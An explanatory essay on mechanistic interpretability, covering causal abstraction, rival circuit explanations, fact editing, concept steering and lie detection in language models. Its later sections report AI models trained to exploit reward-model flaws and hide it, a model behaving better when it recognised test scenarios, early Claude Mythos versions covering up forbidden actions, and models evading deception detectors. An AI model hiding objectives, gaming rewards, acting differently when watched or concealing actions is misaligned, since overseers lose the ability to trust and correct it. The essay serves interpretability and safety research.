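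The first risk is real for at least some networks. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, that store each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude. Suppose the magnitudes are 100 for the first symbol, 10 for the second and 1 for the third (these numbers are invented). The sequence A, B, A is then stored as 101*a* + 10*b*, where *a* and *b* are the directions for A and B. No fixed direction stores the first symbol, and using a linear map to swap only the first A would also disturb the third symbol. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly, although some variables in these models need more than one dimension.

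The complexity of the map needed can indicate how the model represents a variable. Pythia-410M began to learn the indirect-object task at around training step 3,000. A map with eight layers matched the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training and even before it. Maps with one or two layers did so only later, and linear maps came close only at the end. The linear score also followed the model's accuracy more closely than the nonlinear score. This suggests that training gradually put the variable into a form that is easy to read and change.

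Sutter and colleagues are inclined to take this as support for linear representations, but admit they can't justify the intuition formally. Even the linear map's score was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so the map may also have learned part of the task. Researchers had the same argument about probes, and one proposed solution was Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. Others have since applied control tasks to causal abstraction, but as with probes, a control only rules out the shortcut it was designed to detect.

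### Judging a map by its predictions

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. Philosophers have known about a similar problem for decades, since Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation. A common reply was to require that the object's parts also have the right causal relations. The theorem shows that this requirement isn't enough if any translation is allowed.

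One solution would be to use an independent account of what states represent to decide which translations are acceptable. Another would be to accept only "natural" translations. Geiger and colleagues don't think a definition of implementation needs either. Even a contrived translation gives researchers perfect control of the network in terms of the algorithm's variables, and Geiger and colleagues consider this enough to say that the network implements the algorithm. But they deny that every true claim about implementation is a good explanation.

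We almost never want to explain only a fixed list of inputs and outputs. If we did, they can't see what more we could ask for. Usually we see a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to know what it will do with new inputs or after further training, and the task often has no precise boundary. An explanation should therefore help us predict cases we haven't seen, which a lookup table can't do because it has no entries for them. If the variables are ones the network uses, a new input should set them correctly, and the rest of the algorithm should run as before.

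An experiment by Sutter and colleagues tests this idea. In their main study of the indirect-object task, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. They then repeated the study on Pythia-410M with entirely different names for training and testing.

| Model and alignment map | New sentences, familiar names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, nonlinear map | Perfect or nearly so | Fails |
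| Fully trained, nonlinear map | Perfect or nearly so | Perfect |
| Fully trained, linear map | Close to perfect | Reasonably high |

This is good evidence for Geiger and colleagues' view. When the names are new, the test distinguishes a model that has learned the task from one that hasn't, even with no limit on the form of the map.

But the experiment also shows that the result of the test depends on which new cases are chosen. With familiar names, the map for the random model did generalise to sentences it had never seen, so a researcher who followed the usual practice of holding back some sentences would have accepted it. To think of holding back names instead, someone had to suspect that the map was learning facts about particular names, and detecting a different shortcut would require a different test.

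Geiger and colleagues also overstate how hard the contrived maps are to find when they write that reversible neural networks could not learn the required interventions. This is true of the algorithm that copies the first object, but reversible networks learned the map for the indirect-object task perfectly, even on random models. One of five additional versions of Pythia-410M was an exception, perhaps because of poor training settings. We therefore can't assume that contrived maps are too hard to learn in practice.

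We may also be unable to choose between two useful algorithms by how well they predict. For the equality task, Sutter and colleagues tested another algorithm, which computes *B*₁ and then does the rest in one step. It matched the trained networks about as well as the algorithm with both comparisons, and it gives the same answers for every new pair of objects. These two algorithms are compatible, because the one that computes only *B*₁ before the final step is just a less detailed description. But if two algorithms had incompatible intermediate steps and predicted equally well, the reply from generalisation would give us no reason to prefer either one. Geiger and colleagues could accept this, since they make the best explanation depend on what we want to predict. Someone who thinks there is a single fact about which algorithm a network runs would find it less satisfying.

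### One small network, thousands of explanations

Simple maps can also produce rival explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could search it exhaustively. Their maps only specified which activations of a group of units count as 0 and which as 1.

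Several algorithms can compute XOR. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and answers yes if the first check succeeds and the second fails. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and answers yes if either check succeeds. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 such formulas that a network of this depth could implement. They wanted to know whether the usual tests would identify just one.

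They first looked for circuits by deleting every possible combination of units and connections and keeping each remainder that still computed XOR perfectly. This left 85 circuits. For each circuit, they then assigned the units logical operations, such as "and" or "or", that were consistent with their activations. The circuits had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, choosing two of the 56 formulas and looking for their variables in the network. Both formulas matched perfectly under interchange interventions. The two had 159 possible placements in total, excluding any that covered only part of another's range.

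Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

These totals don't mean that the network could be running 45,000 different algorithms. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network, so two circuits that differ by one redundant connection would count separately. The circuit search also checks only whether the remaining units produce the right answers. The result for the two formulas is more serious, because both passed a test that changes the internal variables.

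XOR may allow unusually many explanations, since it has only four possible inputs, apart from small random variations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell significantly, at least up to four functions. But a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. The researchers acknowledge that large language models might be different, but argue that someone would then have to explain why.

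Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also ask whether we should reject an entirely different explanation just because it needs one more unit. They suggest that stricter tests might help, such as requiring a reason for leaving out each part of the network. They also consider that we may not need a unique explanation if several are equally good for prediction and control.

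Joshi and colleagues propose reporting an equivalence class, the set of hypotheses that the available experiments cannot tell apart. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. For a language model, suppose that whenever the sentiment of the training examples changes, their topic changes too. A method might reliably recover what changed, but it couldn't separate sentiment from topic. Examples in which only one of them changed could separate the two. A report of the XOR results should likewise list the algorithms that remain possible and the tests that failed to separate them.

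### Counting characters along a curve

Sometimes two descriptions of a network are both correct and hardly compete. For example, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, investigates how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. If the width is 40 characters and the current line has 34, there is room for a space and the word "train", but not for "station". The model therefore needs to track the width, the number of characters so far and the length of the next word, although its input is tokens rather than characters.

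In one description, the model has a family of features for the number of characters so far, each active over a certain range of counts. The ranges overlap, so the count can be read from which features are active and how strongly. If one feature is most active at 30 and its neighbour at 40, and both are moderately active, the count is between 30 and 40.

The other description uses geometry. As the line gets longer, the model's state moves along a curve that bends through a few dimensions. A curve like this is a one-dimensional manifold, which explains the title. The features mark successive stretches of the curve, so the position on the curve and the pattern of feature activities carry largely the same information.

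Both descriptions also cover the next step, in which attention heads estimate how much space is left. In terms of features, a head responds strongly to certain pairs, such as a count of about 35 with a width of about 40. With ten features for the count and ten for the width, there would be 100 pairs to list. In terms of geometry, the head turns one curve relative to the other. To see how this works, suppose both curves were circles on which each character corresponds to 3°. If the head turns the count *i* forward by 15° and compares it with the width *w*, the strength of the match is

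$$\cos\big(3^\circ \times (w - i) - 15^\circ\big)$$

This is greatest when exactly five characters remain, whatever the line width. The real curves are more complicated, and several heads together estimate the distance to the end of the line. The model then represents the space remaining and the length of the next word in roughly perpendicular directions. When these two quantities are plotted against each other, a straight line separates the words that fit from those that don't, so later layers can use a weighted sum to determine whether the next word fits.

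Here it is very hard to study the algorithm and the representation separately. "Subtract the count from the width" describes what the heads achieve, but turning a curve amounts to subtraction only because of how the curve represents numbers. We also say that a position on the curve represents a character count, rather than some other quantity that grows along a line, partly because the model uses it to predict where the line will break. Gurnee and colleagues supported their account with interventions. They also found sequences of characters that disrupt the counting mechanism, which they compare to visual illusions. These sequences are a natural example of misrepresentation because they disrupt the count without anyone changing the model's internal state by hand.

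The curve also suggests a partial answer to the dilemma about maps. Researchers can find it by averaging the model's states for each character count, without assuming any particular algorithm for breaking lines. If they then allow only maps that follow the curve, they have a reason for the restriction besides making their algorithm fit. They still have to choose what to average over, so the method relies on some assumptions about content. Geiger and colleagues think linear maps can be justified partly because they suit the way networks work. They expect that researchers will also need to deal with more complex geometries, and cite 2026 papers on these by Karkada and colleagues and by Wurgaft and colleagues.

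### Steering along the curve

Curved representations also affect how researchers should intervene. Manifold steering moves activations along the curve, rather than in a straight line as ordinary steering does.

On the imaginary circle with 3° for each character, a count of 20 is at 60° and a count of 60 is at 180°. The midpoint of the straight line between them is in the right direction for 40 but only half as far from the centre as it should be, like the midpoints in the Pizza algorithm. On a curve that bends through several dimensions, the midpoint might not correspond to any count. If the model then behaved strangely, we couldn't tell whether the proposed representation was wrong or the intervention had produced a state the model never normally has. Steering along the curve instead would take the state through the counts in between, and the predicted line breaks should shift with it.

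A smooth shift wouldn't favour the geometric description over the feature-based one, since moving along the curve also reduces the activity of one feature as it increases the next. Researchers could distinguish the two by activating the features for counts of 20 and 60 at the same time. If the features are independent variables, the model might act as if it had two counts. If position on the curve is the real variable, the combination has no clear meaning, and the later layers should treat it as a weak or distorted version of a single count.

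## Which kind of explanation does a practical task need?

A company that wants to block requests for malware can use a probe without knowing how its model reads those requests. Someone who suspects the model of misleading its users has to find out much more. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate four claims about a network that are easy to confuse, and they illustrate the differences with research on brains:

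1. **Information is present.** Researchers can decode the category of an object from many parts of the human visual system.
2. **The system uses the information.** Only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise the object.
3. **A component has a specific role.** When experimenters briefly silence a certain brain region in a zebra finch, its song breaks down at once. When they destroy the region, the bird recovers. The sudden silencing also disturbs other regions downstream, so the immediate effect doesn't show what the silenced region does.
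4. **The roles are organised in a certain way.** While a mouse prepares a movement, neurons on both sides of its brain are active. If experimenters silence one side for a moment, its activity soon recovers, but if they silence both, it doesn't recover before the mouse has to move. Either side can therefore maintain the plan and restore the other.

Researchers do not have to establish these claims in a fixed order. A later result may make them reconsider whether to study neurons, features or something larger. Every answer also depends on how they measured it. Activation patching, for example, can give different results if they corrupt the input differently.

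Practical claims differ in how many of these steps they require:

| Practical claim | What researchers have to show |
|---|---|
| This message asks for malware | The information is present, for the kinds of message the tool will receive |
| Adding this vector makes the model write about baseball | Changing the state changes the output |
| This edit replaced one fact and nothing else | The same, plus tests for side effects |
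| The model has a hidden objective | A state affects behaviour in many situations, in the way a goal would |
| The model is trying to deceive the user | Several states have specific roles, and they are connected in the right way |

### Changing a fact

Meng and colleagues used the results of their patching experiments, which they call causal tracing, to design their editing method, ROME. It treats the second weight matrix *W* of an MLP as a memory that returns a value when it receives a key. The key *k* is the MLP's internal activity at the last token of the subject, such as "Space Needle", averaged over several texts that end with the subject. The value *v* is an output that would make the model give the new answer, such as "Paris". ROME finds *v* by optimisation and then changes the weights:

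$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v - Wk}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}$$

Multiplying the new matrix by *k* gives exactly *v*. The matrix *C* summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, and the edit uses it to disturb other memories as little as possible. Some disturbance is hard to avoid. For example, if *C* is the identity matrix and *k* is (1, 0), the edit doesn't change the output for the key (0, 1), but it shifts the output for (0.6, 0.8) by 60% as much as it shifts the output for *k*.

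Meng and colleagues therefore also tested similar subjects whose answers should not have changed. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL preferred the right answer for 78.1% of these. After ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, the figure fell to 40.4%, although the model had learned the new fact every time. After ROME, it was 75.4%. In one example, the edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine. Two rival methods also made the model describe Robert Millikan, another physicist, as a medical scientist, but ROME did not.

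ROME worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, where causal tracing had also found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues, who compared averages over many facts, took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* instead compared tracing and editing one fact at a time, for 652 facts that GPT-J knew. If tracing indicates where to edit, an edit at a given layer should work better for the facts that tracing locates there.

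A larger tracing effect did not predict a more successful edit. At layer 6, which ROME uses by default in GPT-J, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

These two figures may understate tracing's value, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. However, the paper also reports results for other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite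 noise in the subject's vectors, which is almost the same task as causal tracing.

The paper suggests that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. Since each layer adds to the residual stream, an edit to one layer may override what other layers contribute. If so, causal tracing and editing answer different questions, and the failure of one to predict the other doesn't refute either. Tracing still helped identify the subject's last token as a good place to edit. The experiments covered only short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

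Someone who only wants to change an answer can therefore try several layers and keep the edit that works best and has the fewest side effects. Removing dangerous information is harder, because an edit that overrides the old answer may leave the information elsewhere in the network. The paper's test of erasure measured how unlikely the old answer became, so it can't show whether a different prompt or further training would bring it back. Knowing every place where the model stores the fact would still help with removing it.

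### Detecting and steering a known property

Many practical tasks start with a concept that somebody can name. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to detect 500 such concepts in text and to make a model write about them, using versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 training examples with the concept and 72 without it. The detection test also included harder cases, in which a word related to the concept was used in a different sense.

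For detection, they report the chance that a method gives a higher score to a random text with the concept than to one without it. Guessing would achieve 0.5. For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/\text{concept} + 1/\text{instruction} + 1/\text{fluency}}$$

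An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the score zero. A model that replies to every question with fluent sentences about baseball therefore scores zero.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
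| Difference between the average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Linear probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. To see how this can happen, suppose unit 1 stores a concept plus an unrelated quantity, such as sentence length, and unit 2 stores only the length. The best probe subtracts unit 2 from unit 1 to cancel out length, so its direction is (1, −1). But when the concept appears in a text, only unit 1 changes, so the direction for steering is (1, 0). Steering along the probe's direction would also change unit 2, and with it the model's representation of length.

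Counting words does nearly as well as the best probes without using the model's activations, so it is a strong baseline of the kind Garg recommends. Wu and colleagues explain that word counting exploits statistical patterns in text written by language models. This matters little to someone who only wants to filter texts, as long as the filter also works on real texts.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' messages and tested them on kinds of message that were not in the training data. Ordinary linear probes were close to perfect. Probes that could use only a few features from a sparse autoencoder did worse, especially on the unfamiliar messages. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

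#### Were the features badly labelled?

The poor scores for sparse autoencoders in *AxBench* could be due to the features or to their labels. Wu and colleagues took the labels from Neuronpedia, where a language model had written them. They acknowledge that such labels often describe single words and miss more abstract concepts. When they chose features using the training examples instead, detection improved greatly, but steering did not.

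In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead labelled features using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they found the tag that best matched how often the feature was active in each post. They kept the 50 best matches in each forum and used those features to steer the 9-billion-parameter Gemma. For several forums, the features came close to LoRA's score in *AxBench*. With Neuronpedia's labels, they got roughly the same poor results as Wu and colleagues, so the new method of selecting and labelling features substantially improved steering.

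The tasks also differed, because Wu and colleagues started from a list of concepts and asked each method to steer towards them, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the topics for which they had found a well-matched feature. Their result shows that some features have the effects their labels suggest, but a developer with a particular topic in mind might not find a feature for it. Prompting was still better, and it also improved with the simpler labels. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with features "controlled damage" and consider it mainly useful in research, for checking that a label is right.

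If we can name a property, prompting is thus the first thing to try for steering it, and a linear probe or a prompt is the first thing to try for detecting it. Neither method requires explaining the model's algorithm. One reason to use something else is that a prompt may fail, for example if a user finds a way around it.

### Finding an unknown objective

Probes and prompts are less useful if nobody knows what to look for. An auditor can instead browse the features of a sparse autoencoder for something unexpected.

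In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden objective. The researchers first trained the model on documents about invented flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One invented flaw was a preference for recipes with chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit many of the flaws and to hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited some flaws that it had encountered only in the documents. This is evidence of a general objective, since separately trained habits would not have extended to the new cases.

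Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three of them found the objective. These three had access to the model's internals and training data, and used sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and unusual prompts. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

The study shows that auditors with more access can succeed where others fail, but it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. The training documents described the flaws openly, so auditors could also find the answer by searching the data well. A real model might acquire an objective that no document describes. The result still fits a sensible division of labour, in which auditors use features to form a hypothesis and other evidence to test it. An auditor might notice a feature about reward models, then ask the model for recipes and check whether they contain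 too much chocolate. She needs to understand how the objective affects behaviour, but not every step by which the model adds the chocolate.

Anthropic has since used internal features in its system cards, the documents that describe a model's abilities and risks at its release. For the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card, in September 2025, researchers looked for features whose activity on test scenarios had increased during training. Some of these features concerned fake or suspicious content. When the researchers suppressed them, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, which suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on recognising that the situation was artificial. As with erasure, researchers need to compare this result with the effect of suppressing random directions.

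### Does a "deception" feature show an intention to deceive?

In philosophy, deceiving someone usually means giving them a false belief on purpose. Williams and colleagues use this definition to distinguish deception from fiction, role-play and mistakes, in which a model can say false things without deceiving anyone. A model can also deceive someone by leaving out something important, even if everything it says is true.

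A feature labeled "deception" could be active in any of these cases, or when the model is reading about a swindler or suspects that the user is lying. As with Chalmers's example of "kill" and "humans", we can't tell from the active concept who is deceiving whom or whether the model aims to deceive.

In a system card from April 2026, Anthropic reported that early versions of Claude Mythos Preview had sometimes covered up actions they were not allowed to take. Features related to concealment and avoiding suspicion were active at the time, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model registered what it was doing as deceptive. The behaviour is a large part of the evidence, because the same features would not be alarming if they were active while the model summarised a spy novel. The features make innocent explanations less likely, such as that the model was only tidying up its files, but a model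 could represent its actions as concealment without having concealment as its goal.

We could avoid the problem by calling a model deceptive whenever it regularly misleads people, whatever happens inside it. This definition may be enough for some purposes, such as protecting customers. But it would let us detect deception from behaviour alone, and Williams and colleagues point out that people who hope to detect deception from internal states are assuming a richer notion of it.

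#### Comparing what a model says with what it believes

One way to detect lies is to look for a mismatch between what a model says and what it believes. In 2023, two groups of researchers trained probes that could classify statements as true or false from a model's activations. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that the probes generalised badly, and that a state is a belief only if the system uses it in a way that fits its content. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark responded with new datasets and with interventions on the states they had found. Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four criteria for belief, which a state can meet to varying degrees. Over this exchange, the research moved from claiming that information is present in a model to claiming that the model uses it.

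Even a good belief detector would not show what a model intends. Suppose an AI sales assistant tells a customer that a jacket is in stock, while a probe indicates that the model represents it as sold out. The model might be trying to keep the customer on the site, or it might be repeating a standard reply it learned in training.

To separate these explanations, researchers could tell the model that the customer has the stock list open. If the false statement is meant to mislead the customer, it will no longer work, and the model should drop it or try something else. If it is only a standard reply, the model will probably repeat it. Researchers could also test whether the model's representation of what the customer knows helps produce the false statement. They would look for the state that holds this representation, replace it with the one from another conversation, and see whether the statement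 changes. This evidence would be about the roles of several states and the connections between them, which are the third and fourth steps in Hu and colleagues' account.

Williams and colleagues also warn against treating behaviour as a poor substitute for internal evidence. Unexpected answers and patterns of failure can suggest which mechanism to look for, as with the sales assistant's changed behaviour.

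Some mechanisms that hide information are acceptable. Williams and colleagues imagine one harmful mechanism and two acceptable ones. The first hides a model's ability to write malware when regulators test it. The second withholds the home addresses of public figures. The third withholds a diagnosis from a user with chest pain and directs them to emergency care. A detector for concealment might flag all three, but developers should remove only the first. To tell them apart, developers need to know what each mechanism responds to and what purpose it serves, and they need to decide who has a right to the information.

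Lie detectors also have trouble with sophisticated deception and with models that have learned to evade detection, as Naseem (2026) notes in the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*. A detector can therefore lose its value if developers train a model until the detector stops raising alarms.

### How much of the model do we need to understand?

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that interpretability researchers should stop making complete reverse engineering their main aim. In their "pragmatic" programme, researchers start from a problem that matters for safety, choose a task on which they can measure progress, and try the simplest method first. They use more elaborate methods only if these do better. Nanda and colleagues cited the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one example, because fairly simple steering had helped answer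 an important question about a real model.

Experience with sparse autoencoders is a strong argument for comparing interpretability methods on practical tasks early. Researchers spent years improving how well these networks rebuilt activations and how clear their features looked, but neither measure showed whether the features were useful. When researchers finally compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes and prompts on practical tasks, the simpler methods often did better.

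Leo Gao of OpenAI, who worked on the weight-sparse transformers, defended the ambitious programme in the same month. The case for it is that an explanation of the mechanism should still hold in situations nobody has tested. A programmer who finds the cause of an error can often tell when it will return, but one who has only made the error message disappear can't. Similarly, a probe for deception that works on today's examples may fail without warning on a more capable model. Explaining the mechanism had a small success with the circuit for closing brackets in a weight-sparse transformer, which let researchers predict which lists the model would get wrong.

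Research from 2026 offers some support to both sides. Jørgensen and Hansen's results suggest that poor labels caused some of the disappointment with sparse autoencoders, so a method that does badly in one practical comparison may deserve another. But their best result is still worse than a prompt's. Work on weight-sparse transformers has progressed from small circuits to explaining individual weights, although only in these compute-intensive models.

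Williams and colleagues think researchers should choose the level of description that suits their purpose, whether that is to control outputs, understand generalisation or detect deception, and they reject the idea that a network has one true decomposition. On this view, the two programmes can both be right about different tasks. For changing a fact or filtering messages, the pragmatic side has the better case, since developers can test the result directly and replace a tool that fails.

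Deception is harder for both programmes. The pragmatic programme needs test cases with known answers, and researchers can get these by training a model to deceive, as Marks and colleagues did with their hidden objective. But a model that learned to deceive on its own might not look the same inside. The ambitious programme could in principle do without such cases, but only if its explanation were nearly complete. The circuit for indirect objects reproduced most of GPT-2 small's performance but missed other ways the model could do the task. An equally good account of how a model answers honestly could miss a mechanism that the model uses only when it deceives.
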